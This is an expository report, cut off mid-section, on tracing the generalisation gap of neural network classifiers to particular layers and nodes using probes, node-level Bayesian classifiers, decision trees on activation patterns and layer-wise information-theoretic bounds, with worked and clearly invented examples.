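# Locating generalisation error in neural networks using internal classifiers

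## Generalisation error, layers and internal classifiers

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the network's many numerical weights until its answers agree with the labels on a training set of examples. People want the network to classify new examples correctly too, but it usually does somewhat worse on them. The standard measure of this shortfall uses only the network's final answers. A smaller body of work tries to trace the shortfall to particular parts of the network by turning nodes, groups of nodes or whole layers into classifiers and scoring each one on training examples and new ones.

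### Training error, test error and the gap

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the same share for a test set, a separate sample from the same source that the training procedure never uses. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so a network that misclassifies 2% of its training images and 10% of its test images has a gap of 8 percentage points. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines generalisation error in essentially this way. It adds that the expected error over the whole distribution behind the examples is what really matters, and that a test set only estimates it. With 10,000 test examples the estimate is fairly precise (at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points). Some authors use "generalisation error" for the test error itself, but from here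 on this report uses it for the gap.

A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that guesses at random among ten classes gets about 90% wrong on both the training and test sets, so its gap is about zero. We therefore need to read the gap alongside the test error, especially when every layer has its own gap.

Training error alone is even less informative about generalisation. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, with an experiment that much of the later work copies. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The labels then had no connection to the pictures, so nothing a network learned from this data could help it classify a new picture. They then trained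 ordinary networks on the data without changing the training settings.

The networks fitted the random labels anyway. A convolutional network of the Inception type, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. On test images it scored 85.75% when trained on true labels and 9.78%, about what guessing would give, when trained on random ones. With training accuracy unchanged, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 points to about 90. A plainer network with three layers of 512 nodes also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but scored only 52.39% on the test images. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated version of the paper,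 suggests that some tuning would probably have allowed the network to fit the rest.

Perfect training accuracy is therefore compatible with test accuracy of 86%, 52% or 10%. When training error is zero, the gap equals the test error, so it adds no information at the output of such a network.

It is still an open question why networks that can fit noise do so well on real data. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap when the set of functions a method can produce has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, but the random-label result shows that deep networks don't meet this condition. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review the newer explanations. According to most of these, training favours "simple" solutions among all those that fit. They know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity, which is a property of an individual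 model, to a small gap. The capacity to memorise, however, can be measured. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that when GPT-family language models were trained on uniformly random data, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 kilobytes for a model with a million parameters.

Test error is a better guide than training error, but it is an average over examples, so it doesn't show which kinds of example the network gets wrong. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled the ten CIFAR-10 classes as either "animal" or "object", then mislabelled 30% of the training cats as "object". Cats are a tenth of the pictures, so only 3% of all training labels were wrong. They trained a large convolutional network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. On the test set, it classified roughly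 30% of the cats as objects and the other animals much as before. This adds about 3 points to the overall test error, which would be the same if those mistakes were spread evenly across all ten classes.

None of this network's training labels identified which animals were cats. To confine its mistakes to cats, the network must have separated them from dogs and horses internally, although the task did not require it. Two exceptions are consistent with this interpretation. A fully connected network, which has trouble telling cats from dogs even with the real labels, does not concentrate its errors in this way. Neither does the convolutional network if training stops before it has fitted the wrong labels.

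### Layers, representations and probes

An average over examples also leaves open which part of the network is responsible, and to ask that one needs names for the parts. The basic unit is the node. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the result. The activation function in most of the node-level work is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero; a node is active for an example when its sum is positive. Nodes sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

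T₀ = x,  T_l = φ_l(W_l T_{l−1}),

where x is the input, W_l holds the weights of layer l and φ_l is its activation function. The vector T_l is the layer's representation of x. In the plain network with three layers of 512 nodes, each picture becomes a list of 512 numbers, then another, then a third. The read-out turns the last of these lists into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

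Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, point out that unless some connections skip layers, the activations of one layer fully determine the activations of every layer after it. A later layer therefore cannot hold information about the input that an earlier one lacked, but it can discard or rearrange information. Rearranging is the main benefit, since two classes that are tangled together as pixels may be separated some layers later by a flat boundary that a very simple classifier can find.

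An internal classifier is any rule that predicts the class from activations inside the network. It can use a whole layer or a single node. Davel and colleagues, for example, estimated class probabilities from one node's activation. The most common kind is the probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations at one layer. The experimenter fits the probe on the training examples after the network is trained, without changing the network's weights. Scoring the probe on training and test examples gives that layer's training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them.

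According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, high probe accuracy means only that one can decode the property from the activations. This finding is correlational, and weaker than a causal claim about what the network does with the information.

### Two invented networks

An invented example shows what probes can add. Networks A and B both score 100% on their training set and 80% on their test set, so judged by their outputs they are equally good, each with a gap of 20 points. The table gives invented results for probes fitted at four successive depths in each network.

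| Depth | A: training / test accuracy (%) | A: gap (points) | B: training / test accuracy (%) | B: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 / 70 | 5 | 66 / 60 | 6 |
| 2 | 92 / 85 | 7 | 82 / 70 | 12 |
| 3 | 97 / 88 | 9 | 95 / 78 | 17 |
| 4 | 100 / 80 | 20 | 100 / 80 | 20 |

A probe on the third layer of network A classifies 88% of the test examples correctly, compared with 80% for A itself, so that layer contains usable information about the true class that A doesn't use in its final answers. Network B also gets 80% right, and no probe at any of its layers does better.

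The gap columns are less helpful than one might hope, because the gap can widen while test accuracy improves. A widening gap means only that training accuracy rose faster than test accuracy, or fell more slowly. Between the first and third depths, A's gap rises from 5 points to 9 and B's nearly triples, yet test accuracy climbs by 18 points in both networks. The gap grows at every step in both, but test accuracy drops only at A's last step, where training accuracy gains 3 points, test accuracy loses 8, and the gap grows by 11.

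The table does not establish that A's fourth layer is at fault or that B's trouble starts early. Training shaped all of A's layers together, and features that memorise particular examples may already be present in the third layer but only start to dominate what the probe picks up in the fourth. Cutting A off after its third layer and using the probe as a new read-out would give 88%. This shows that a better read-out exists, not that changing the fourth layer's weights could repair the network as it stands. In B, a more flexible probe might find information at the third depth that this one missed.

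Real networks can look like A. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits after redrawing 80% of the training labels at random. The network's test accuracy on true labels was 34%. A probe on its later layers, fitted with the same corrupted labels, reached over 80%. They also found one case closer to B, an 18-layer convolutional network with 20% of its labels redrawn, where the best probe was slightly less accurate than the network.

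### Three meanings of "locating" the error

Much of the disagreement over where overfitting arises comes from using "where" in three senses.

In one sense, locating generalisation error means finding the depth at which information about the true label stops being available to a classifier. In network A, this happens between the third depth and the fourth. Ketha and Ramaswamy frame their question this way, asking whether training on wrong labels spoils the representations in every layer or whether some layers keep information that the network's output does not use. The answer depends on the method used to read the representations. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic with 80% label noise and recovered near-perfect test accuracy from the networks' internal structure, using a frequency-based method suited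 to this kind of arithmetic. A general-purpose method, which split each network into a generalising part and a memorising part, improved on the network's own predictions by less, so someone with only that method would have concluded that much of the information was gone.

Locating error can also mean finding the part of the network that, when changed, removes the error. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the belief, based partly on reading representations layer by layer, that networks memorise mislabelled examples in their last few layers. They reset the weights of one layer at a time to their values from earlier in training. Resetting the final layers had little effect on the network's memorisation of the wrong labels. A probe can therefore find that mislabelled examples are resolved only late in the network, even though the late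 layers' particular weights are dispensable.

Interventions can mislead, because damaging a layer that all the computation passes through removes sound answers as well as memorised ones. Maini and colleagues found that the layers that mattered for mislabelled examples also mattered for clean ones. They separated the two much more cleanly with a modified form of training that steers memorisation into nodes chosen beforehand. Switching those nodes off cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 training examples from 99% to 3%, with only a minor loss on clean ones, and reduced the generalisation gap. This is good evidence that training can confine memorisation to chosen nodes, but weaker evidence about where ordinary training puts it.

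The remaining sense is theoretical. Some theorems compute an upper limit on the generalisation gap from the representation at a particular layer, so one can ask which layer the limit depends on. He and colleagues prove two such results, both based on how much the distribution of a layer's representations differs between training examples and new ones. In the first, the limit never increases with depth, so the last layer always gives the tightest value. In the second, which measures the difference by how far one distribution must be moved to match the other, any layer may give the tightest value. They call that layer the "generalization funnel", and in their numerical example its position varied with the problem and the training method. Two correct theorems can therefore single out different layers of the same network. The layer that gives the lowest limit also need not be one where a change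 would reduce the error, or one where a probe's test accuracy falls.

Probe studies, including those on networks trained with corrupted labels and most of those on large pretrained models, concern readability. Prediction depth, the earliest layer from which internal classifiers agree with the network's final answer for an example, also concerns readability. Experiments that reset, remove or retrain parts of a network concern intervention, and bounds on the gap concern the theoretical sense. Comparisons across many networks instead test whether some internal measurement predicts the size of the gap. A measurement can do that well without locating the error in any of the three senses.

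## Theory: what each node learns from, and what can be attributed to a layer

To attribute part of the generalisation gap to a node or a layer, it helps to know what shaped its weights. In a ReLU network, only the training examples that activate a node change its incoming weights, but the size and direction of the change depend on all the layers after the node.

### The weight update, step by step

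Davel and colleagues derive the update for a fully connected network trained by gradient descent. Let a_{l−1,i} be the activation of node i in layer l−1, and w_{l,j,i} the weight that connects it to node j in layer l. Node j computes the sum

z_{l,j} = Σ_i w_{l,j,i} a_{l−1,i}

and passes on max(0, z_{l,j}). Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against the derivative of the loss E, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

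Δw_{l,j,i} = −η ∂E/∂w_{l,j,i},

where η is the learning rate. The weight affects the loss only through z_{l,j}, and raising the weight by one unit raises that sum by a_{l−1,i}. The chain rule therefore gives

∂E/∂w_{l,j,i} = a_{l−1,i} · ∂E/∂z_{l,j}.

The ReLU acts as a switch. Its slope, θ_{l,j}, is 1 when z_{l,j} is positive and 0 otherwise. A small change in z_{l,j} reaches the next layer only if the switch is on, and it then reaches each node k there in proportion to the connecting weight:

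∂E/∂z_{l,j} = θ_{l,j} Σ_k w_{l+1,k,j} · ∂E/∂z_{l+1,k}.

Training software applies this rule one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. Davel and colleagues instead substitute the rule into itself until only output nodes remain. Each substitution brings in one more weight and one more switch, so the result is a sum over every path from node j to an output. A path with even one inactive node contributes zero, which leaves the active paths:

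C_{l,j} = Σ over active paths p of (product of the weights along p) × λ_p.

Here λ_p is the derivative of the loss at the output where the path ends. For the two most common losses, it is the output error (the network's output minus the target). *Using Summary Layers to Probe Neural Network Behaviour* (Davel, 2020) calls C_{l,j} the node-supported cost, which is the part of an example's final error traceable to the active paths leaving node j.

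For a batch of B examples, the complete update is

Δw_{l,j,i} = −(η/B) Σ_{s in S_{l,j}} a^s_{l−1,i} C^s_{l,j},

where the superscript s marks values for example s, and S_{l,j} is the node's sample set, the examples in the batch for which z_{l,j} is positive. Examples outside the sample set drop out of the sum. So do examples for which the sending node i is inactive, because a^s_{l−1,i} is then zero.

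### Two nodes and three examples

A small made-up network illustrates the update. It has two inputs, two hidden nodes (A and B), and one output for each of two classes. A's incoming weights are (1, −1) and B's are (−1, 2). A's outgoing weights are 0.5 to both outputs, while B's are −1 to the class 1 output and 0.5 to the class 2 output. The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and the loss is half the squared error.

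| Example | Input | Class | Activations of A, B | Outputs | Output errors | Cost at A | Cost at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0, 2 | −2, 1 | −2, 0 | none | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 1 | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1 | −1.5, 1 | −0.25 | 2 |

A's sample set contains examples 1 and 3, and B's contains examples 2 and 3. With a learning rate of 0.3 and three examples in the batch, η/B is 0.1, and the incoming weights change by

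A: −0.1 × [0 × (1, 0) − 0.25 × (3, 2)] = (0.075, 0.05)

B: −0.1 × [2 × (0, 1) + 2 × (3, 2)] = (−0.6, −0.6).

An example can influence a node directly only if it is in the node's sample set, but being in the set doesn't guarantee any influence. Example 1 is in A's sample set but has no effect on A's incoming weights, because the costs of its two paths (−0.25 and 0.25) cancel. One output is too low for this example, the other is too high by the same amount, and A feeds both equally. Davel points out that the node-supported cost is then the same as for a node whose paths all have almost no cost.

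Sample sets also change during training. B's new incoming weights are (−1.6, 1.4), which give example 3 a sum of −2. Example 3 has therefore left B's sample set, and only example 2 will affect B's incoming weights at the next step. The same update also changed the outgoing weights, and the network now classifies all three examples correctly. Before the update, it classified only example 2 correctly and tied on example 1.

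Example 2 never activated A, but it can still affect A indirectly. It changes B's weights, and B helps determine the output errors that reach A for other examples.

### What the sample set does and does not explain

Theunissen (2021) describes the sample set geometrically in *Generalization in deep learning*. A node is active for a sample when the angle between the node's incoming weights and the previous layer's representation of that sample is less than 90 degrees. The node's sample set therefore lies on one side of a flat boundary in the previous layer's representation space. The samples in the set share this property but may come from several classes.

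Davel and colleagues found that nodes' sample sets varied with depth in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the first two hidden layers, most nodes were active for some examples from several classes. Some early nodes were active for only one or two examples. In the deeper layers, a node was active for either nearly all of a class or almost none of it.

A node of that last kind is an obvious candidate for memorisation, since only those one or two examples can adjust its incoming weights. A small sample set doesn't prove memorisation, though, because the node may have little effect on the output or may have picked up a rare feature that also helps on new examples. Later experiments with corrupted data test more directly which nodes fit noise.

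The update also describes plain gradient descent, which few people use on its own. Theunissen notes that momentum, a common addition, carries over part of the previous step, which may have come from other examples and other paths. Adam, a popular training method, uses running averages of past gradients. With either one, a node's weights can keep changing when no example in the current batch activates it. With smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, no sharp line separates the examples that activate a node from those that don't, because every example contributes to some degree.

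### The same network with different layers

The update links each node to specific examples, but measuring how much each layer contributes to the gap is harder, partly because many different sets of weights can produce the same function. For any positive number c, a ReLU satisfies max(0, z/c) = max(0, z)/c, so dividing all of a node's incoming weights by c and multiplying all its outgoing weights by c leaves every output of the network unchanged.

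In the small network above, dividing A's incoming weights by 10 reduces its activation from 1 to 0.1, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 restores the outputs. The two versions of the network make identical predictions but would train differently. A's node-supported costs are now ten times larger, so the next training step would move its incoming weights ten times as far, even though those weights are a tenth of their original size. Judging A's role in the first layer by the size of its weights would make that role look minor.

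This rescaling does not change the sample sets, because the sign of each sum stays the same. It also does not change the accuracy of a linear probe with no penalty on its weights, because the probe can undo the scaling. A probe that penalises large weights or compares examples by distance may score differently after the rescaling, even though the network still computes the same function.

Davel addresses this by normalising the weights before any analysis. Starting from the first layer, the procedure divides each node's incoming weight vector by its length and multiplies the node's outgoing weights by the same length. Davel checked on a network with 300 hidden nodes that the results were identical before and after. Normalisation makes nodes comparable by a convention that moves the accumulated scale into the output weights. It can't show which layer the scale belongs to, because the network's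 function doesn't determine that.

Fixing the scale does not show how layers work together. In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) trained networks on two-dimensional data that a straight line could separate. The networks almost always ended up as linear classifiers, however many layers they had. The sizes of the weight matrices do not reveal this linearity, because it depends on how the signs and directions of the weights fit together across layers. They conclude that a layer can be judged well behaved only in the context of the whole network.

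They instead divide the network into a logical circuit. A ReLU takes the maximum of its input and zero, so one can write a network's output as nested maximums and minimums of linear functions. A maximum is at least zero when any of its terms is at least zero, and a minimum is at least zero when all of its terms are. Checking whether the output is at least zero therefore amounts to combining linear classifiers with ORs and ANDs, and this circuit gives exactly the same answers as the network.

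In one case, the circuit helped Snyder and Vishwanath find a fault. A network trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 had 100% training accuracy and 78% test accuracy. Its circuit included an internal classifier whose function was to exclude fours. The network misclassified none of the training fours but 45% of the test fours. They replaced that classifier with a separately trained network, which cut the error on test fours to 9% and raised overall test accuracy to 83%.

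This is a convincing way of locating an error, although the faulty part was a component of the circuit and not a layer. Some of the improvement may come from extra information, since training the replacement required knowing which digits were fours, and the original labels gave only the two groups. The method is also hard to scale up because it needs the on/off patterns that occur along the network's decision boundary, and Snyder and Vishwanath had no efficient way of finding them for inputs with many dimensions.

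### What a change in probe accuracy can mean

Probe accuracies avoid some of these problems, but they need careful reading too. Since a layer in a network without skip connections cannot add information about the input, the best conceivable classifier on a later layer cannot beat the best one on an earlier layer. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality,

I(Y; T_{l+1}) ≤ I(Y; T_l),

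where the mutual information I measures how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the label Y. In a residual network, where connections skip over groups of layers, the same argument applies from the output of one group to the output of the next, but not to the layers inside a group.

When a probe's test accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the network has therefore made existing information easier for the probe to use. For example, suppose the input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the label is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The bits fully determine the label, but a linear classifier on them can get at most three of the four combinations right. If two hidden nodes compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), their sum equals the label, so a linear probe on these nodes can get all four right.

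A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. If the next layer kept only the node max(0, x₁ − x₂), the inputs (0, 1) and (0, 0) would both become 0 despite having different labels, and no later layer could separate them. But a layer can also keep every case distinct and arrange them so that no flat boundary divides the classes. A more flexible probe would then recover the label, which would show that the information was there. If that probe fails, the information may be gone, or the probe may still be too weak or have too few examples to learn from.

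Theunissen notes that the classes may not be well separated at the input, but that a network that fits its training labels must separate them at the output. The separation of training examples therefore has to improve somewhere in between, and the probes' training accuracy rises with it. This happens even in a network that has memorised random labels, if the probes are fitted to those labels. Only the test scores can show whether the separation carries over to new examples.

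### Why differences between layer gaps are not contributions

It is tempting to divide the final gap among the layers by subtraction. If G_l is the gap of the probe at layer l, then

G_L = G_1 + (G_2 − G_1) + … + (G_L − G_{L−1}).

For the invented network A, whose probes had gaps of 5, 7, 9 and 20 points, this gives 5 + 2 + 2 + 11 = 20. The equation holds for any list of numbers, so it gives no information about how the network works, and the 11 does not show that the fourth layer is responsible for more than half of the gap.

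The shares also depend on the probe. If a more flexible probe at the third depth had a gap of 14 points instead of 9, the third layer's share would rise from 2 to 7 and the fourth layer's would fall from 11 to 6, even though the network is unchanged. If the gap falls from one layer to the next, the later layer gets a negative share, which might mean that the layer discards memorised detail or only that its probe has more trouble using that detail.

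The shares also don't predict what would happen if one changed a layer. Suppose the first layer contains a feature specific to a few training examples, and probes don't use it until the fourth layer amplifies it. Removing the feature from the first layer might eliminate the 11-point jump, and so might removing the amplification from the fourth. Each layer would then be causally responsible for all 11 points, and the two effects would add up to 22, so effects like these need not sum to the final gap.

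### Bounds that use one layer at a time

Layer-wise bounds instead limit the whole network's gap by quantities defined at a single layer. This gap is a difference in average loss, averaged again over the training sets that could have been drawn and over any randomness in training. The bound therefore applies to a training procedure, and a particular trained network may do better or worse.

The first theorem of He and colleagues gives, for every layer l and n training examples,

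|expected gap| ≤ (σ√2 / n) Σ_i √(M_{l,i} + D_{l,i}).

The constant σ reflects how widely the loss can vary. M_{l,i} is the mutual information between the weights of the later layers and training example i, as represented at layer l together with its label. D_{l,i} is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of that training representation and the distribution for a new example. Both are conditional on the weights up to layer l. The limit is small if the later weights depend little on individual examples and if training examples look like new ones at that layer.

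Whether D or M accounts for the gap depends on where one cuts the network. At the input, D is zero because training and new examples come from the same source, so the entire limit comes from M. At the output, M is zero because no later weights remain, so the entire limit comes from D.

The data-processing inequality ensures that this limit never rises with depth. A lower limit at a later layer does not mean that the layer generalises better, because the limits at all depths apply to the same quantity, the gap of the whole network. Network A's probe gaps grow with depth, yet the KL limits for a network like it would still fall or stay level. If each layer maps different inputs to different representations, the limit is the same at every depth.

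The fall can also be negligible. He et al. work out the formula for a linear network that separates two overlapping clouds of points. With two input dimensions and 100 training examples, the formula gives about 0.2836 at the input and 0.2832 at the output, for a loss that can range from 0 to 4.

He and colleagues obtain a stronger reduction when the layers are random, as with dropout, which switches off nodes at random during training. If each of a layer's d nodes is off with probability δ, one of the terms in the limit shrinks by the factor 1 − δ^d. For two nodes and δ = 0.5 the factor is 0.75, but for 100 nodes it differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰. The theorem is correct, but it offers little support for the idea that depth and dropout help layers of ordinary width. They note that their numerical example favours layers one node wide, and attribute this to a worst-case step in the calculation.

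### The "generalization funnel"

He and colleagues' second theorem replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move one distribution to turn it into the other. This stays finite when the two distributions do not overlap, where the KL divergence can be infinite. For ReLU networks the result is

expected gap ≤ min over l of (ρ₀ / n) Σ_i E[max(1, K_l) × W_{l,i}].

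W_{l,i} is the distance between the training and new-example distributions at layer l, labels included. K_l is the most that the later layers can stretch a difference between two representations, calculated as the product of the largest stretching factors of those layers' weight matrices. The constant ρ₀ limits how fast the loss can change, and E averages over training runs. The layer with the lowest value is the funnel. It can be any layer, according to He and colleagues, who believe it influences generalisation more than the others do.

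The theorem is more restrictive. If training representations are paired with new ones at some layer l, and both members of each pair pass through the remaining layers, the distance within a pair can grow by a factor of at most max(1, K_l). The factor is at least 1 because the label passes through unchanged. The Wasserstein distance at the output is therefore at most max(1, K_l) times the distance at layer l. At the last layer the factor is 1, so this bound equals the output distance, and no other layer can give a lower value.

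A numerical example by He and colleagues seems to contradict this. They built linear networks of ten layers and found the funnel at layer 3, 5 or 7, depending on how they spread the scale over the layers. In each case the layers up to that point shrink the representation to a fifth of the scale needed at the output. The remaining layers therefore have to enlarge it fivefold, but the calculation uses a stretching factor of 1 for them. With the correct factor of 5, the tenth layer has the lowest value in all three cases. This is the rescaling problem again, since shrinking a layer's activations and enlarging the weights that follow can make the distance at that layer as small as one likes.

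Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, extend both theorems to networks that learn a series of tasks and rehearse old ones from a small store of saved examples. Their main bound has one term for drift, the difference at a given layer between the representations of stored examples and those of the old task as a whole. A second term measures how strongly the later weights depend on the stored and new examples. It shrinks with an effective sample size of

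N_eff = 1 / ((T − 1)/m + 1/n)

for T tasks, m stored examples from each old task and n examples from the new one. With five tasks, 100 stored examples per old task and 10,000 new ones, N_eff is only about 25, and collecting more new data would hardly raise it.

Drift is zero at the input, and the dependence on later weights disappears at the output. Gong and colleagues interpret this to mean that the dominant source of error changes with depth. As with He and colleagues' first theorem, one would also expect this pattern from moving the cut along a network whose gap stays the same.

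They are more cautious about the funnel and do not claim that every network has a unique one. They use it to choose which layer to stabilise, picking the one where the product of drift and later stretching is lowest. Their rule leaves out the floor of 1 in max(1, K_l), so the minimum can fall in the middle of the network if the later layers shrink differences. At such a layer, however, the product is no longer a proven bound on the gap. The better evidence for their advice comes from experiments, in which stabilising a middle layer's representations worked better than stabilising those at either end of the network.

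A bound on the generalisation gap can also leave out part of the network. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) treats a network as an encoder, which produces the representation, followed by a classification head. Its bound depends only on the encoder. The paper takes this as support for the intuition that the encoder is responsible for generalisation and the head for reducing training error. However, the bound shows only that the gap is small with any head if the encoder's term is small; if the term is large, the head may still greatly affect the actual gap.

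In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for a network that is already trained. The bound combines the intrinsic dimension of a layer's representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, with the sensitivity of the layers that follow. When the dimension is lower, a growing sample of representations approaches the full distribution faster. The proof needs examples that played no part in training, so it bounds the difference between error on a fresh sample and error on the whole population, rather than the gap between training and test error. For a fixed network and a bounded loss, ordinary sampling already brings error on a fresh sample closer to population error at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the sample size, whatever the dimension.

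Their width experiment does concern the training–test gap. They trained six-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the third layer from 100 nodes to 10. The intrinsic dimension of that layer's representations fell as intended, but their estimate of the network's sensitivity rose, especially at the smallest widths. The training–test gap did not fall steadily.

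## Classifiers built from single nodes and sub-networks

One can treat a single node as a small classifier and test how well its sum z predicts an example's class. This measures how informative the node is about the class, which bounds on a whole network's generalisation gap do not. Davel and colleagues tested the hidden nodes of their trained networks this way, then combined the nodes of each layer into a single prediction.

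### From one node to a prediction

ISPGroup's *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training* gives some reason to expect nodes to separate classes. It reports that, for a given example, the derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden node's activation keeps the same sign throughout training. Training therefore keeps pushing the activation up for some examples and down for others, much as it would if the node were being trained to tell two classes apart.

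Davel and colleagues estimate P(z|y), the probability of the sum z at a node when the example belongs to class y, in three ways:

- The discrete estimate uses only whether the node is active. If z is positive, the estimate is the share of the class's training examples that activate the node. Otherwise it is one minus that share.
- The continuous estimate uses the value of z. A kernel density estimator places a small bump at each value of z observed for the class's training examples and adds the bumps into a smooth curve, whose height at z is the estimate.
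- The combined estimate is the discrete one when the node is inactive and the continuous one when it is active.

The combined estimate is closest to what the node passes on. The continuous estimate also uses the sizes of negative sums, which later layers never receive.

Bayes' rule converts any of these estimates into a probability for each class:

P(y|z) = P(z|y) P(y) / Σ_m P(z|m) P(m),

where P(y) is the share of all examples that belong to class y, and the sum runs over all classes.

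In slides on the work, Davel and colleagues describe a node that is active for 85.4% of the examples in class 1 and 10.5% of those in class 3. If these are the only two classes and are equally common, the discrete estimate gives class 1 a probability of 0.854 / (0.854 + 0.105) = 0.89 when the node is active and 0.146 / (0.146 + 0.895) = 0.14 when it is inactive.

The continuous estimate can distinguish a weak activation from a strong one. For example, if the two curves have heights of 0.12 and 0.08 at a z just above zero, class 1 gets a probability of 0.60. If they have heights of 0.18 and 0.005 at a larger z, it gets 0.97. The discrete estimate is 0.89 in both cases.

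To classify with a whole layer, Davel and colleagues multiply the nodes' probabilities for each class and choose the class with the largest product. In practice they add logarithms, which gives the same ranking:

score(y) = Σ_j log P(y|z_j).

Suppose a second node, active for 30% of class 1 and 60% of class 3, is also active. The first node favours class 1 by 8.1 to 1 and the second favours class 3 by 2 to 1, so together they favour class 1 by about 4.1 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Multiplying these probabilities counts P(y) once per node, which makes no difference when the classes are equally common.

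If a node is active for every training example of a class but off for a new example, the discrete estimate for that class is zero, and this single zero cancels the evidence from all the other nodes. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, studied the same kind of product rule for ordinary data and avoided zeros by adding a small amount to every count.

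The network itself never calculates these probabilities. Davel and colleagues use them to find out what information can be read from each layer.

### Accuracy by layer and during training

Davel and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Some networks had up to ten hidden layers of 100 nodes each, and others had ten layers of 20 to 200 nodes each. They used no dropout or data augmentation, and kept the version of each network with the lowest error on separate validation examples.

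They followed one network, with six layers of 100 nodes, through its training on Fashion-MNIST. In the first layer, the combined classifier was more accurate than the discrete and continuous ones. The differences shrank with depth until all three had almost the same accuracy in the later layers. As training went on, the later layers improved visibly on both training and test images, until their node classifiers matched or slightly exceeded the network's own accuracy. The first layers improved less. Very early in the first epoch (one pass through the training set), the continuous classifier did much worse than the discrete one, but it caught up as training settled.

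In the later layers, knowing which nodes are on is enough to classify about as well as the network does, and knowing the sizes of the sums adds almost nothing to accuracy. The three classifiers may still make different mistakes, even if they are equally accurate.

In the first layer, the continuous classifier was less accurate than the combined one. Davel and colleagues expected the combined classifier to do best because it uses both kinds of information. However, z already shows whether a node is on, so the continuous classifier would do at least as well if the density curves were perfect and the nodes were independent. Its lower accuracy suggests errors in the curves or dependence between nodes, so these accuracies are not a clean measure of how much information a layer contains.

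On Fashion-MNIST, the three classifiers converged only in networks with enough layers, whereas on MNIST they converged at an earlier layer. In narrow networks, the early layers did badly, especially with the discrete classifier. Widening the networks improved all three classifiers in the later layers but seemed to make the continuous classifier worse in the first layers. With sigmoid activations, where a node counted as "on" above 0.5, the discrete classifier still worked well, although the continuous one was slightly better in the deeper layers.

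Davel and colleagues say they do not directly relate this view of networks to generalisation, but they suggest that generalisation comes from general and specific nodes working together. Their test accuracies show that the class information in a layer's nodes carries over to new images. To explain the generalisation gap, they would also need to show that the nodes differ between networks with small and large gaps.

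*Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) gives exact figures for a related classifier. Mouton and Davel recorded which nodes in a layer were on for each training image and fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions, to these on/off patterns. Unlike the product rule, a tree can use combinations of nodes. The table shows their results averaged over three MNIST networks, each with ten layers of 100 nodes and trained on 55,000 images until it fitted every one.

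| Layer | Distinct training patterns | Questions in the tree | Training / test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 100 / 89.60 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 100 / 95.67 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 100 / 97.47 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 100 / 97.77 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 100 / 97.85 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 100 / 97.81 | 2.19 |

The gap here shrinks with depth, the opposite of what happened in the invented networks A and B. Much of the 10.4-point gap in the first layer probably comes from the tree. Almost every training image has its own pattern in that layer, so a tree with thousands of questions can fit the labels by isolating individual images. By layer 10, the tree needs only nine questions, the minimum for separating ten classes, and has far less opportunity to memorise. The shrinking gap therefore does not show that the first layer overfits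 most and later layers correct this.

### Layer perplexity

Davel and colleagues summarise this merging of patterns with a measure they call layer perplexity. For class c and layer l, let N_c be the number of examples in the class and let n be the number that share a particular on/off pattern. The entropy and perplexity are

H(c,l) = −Σ (n/N_c) ln(n/N_c),  P(c,l) = e^{H(c,l)},

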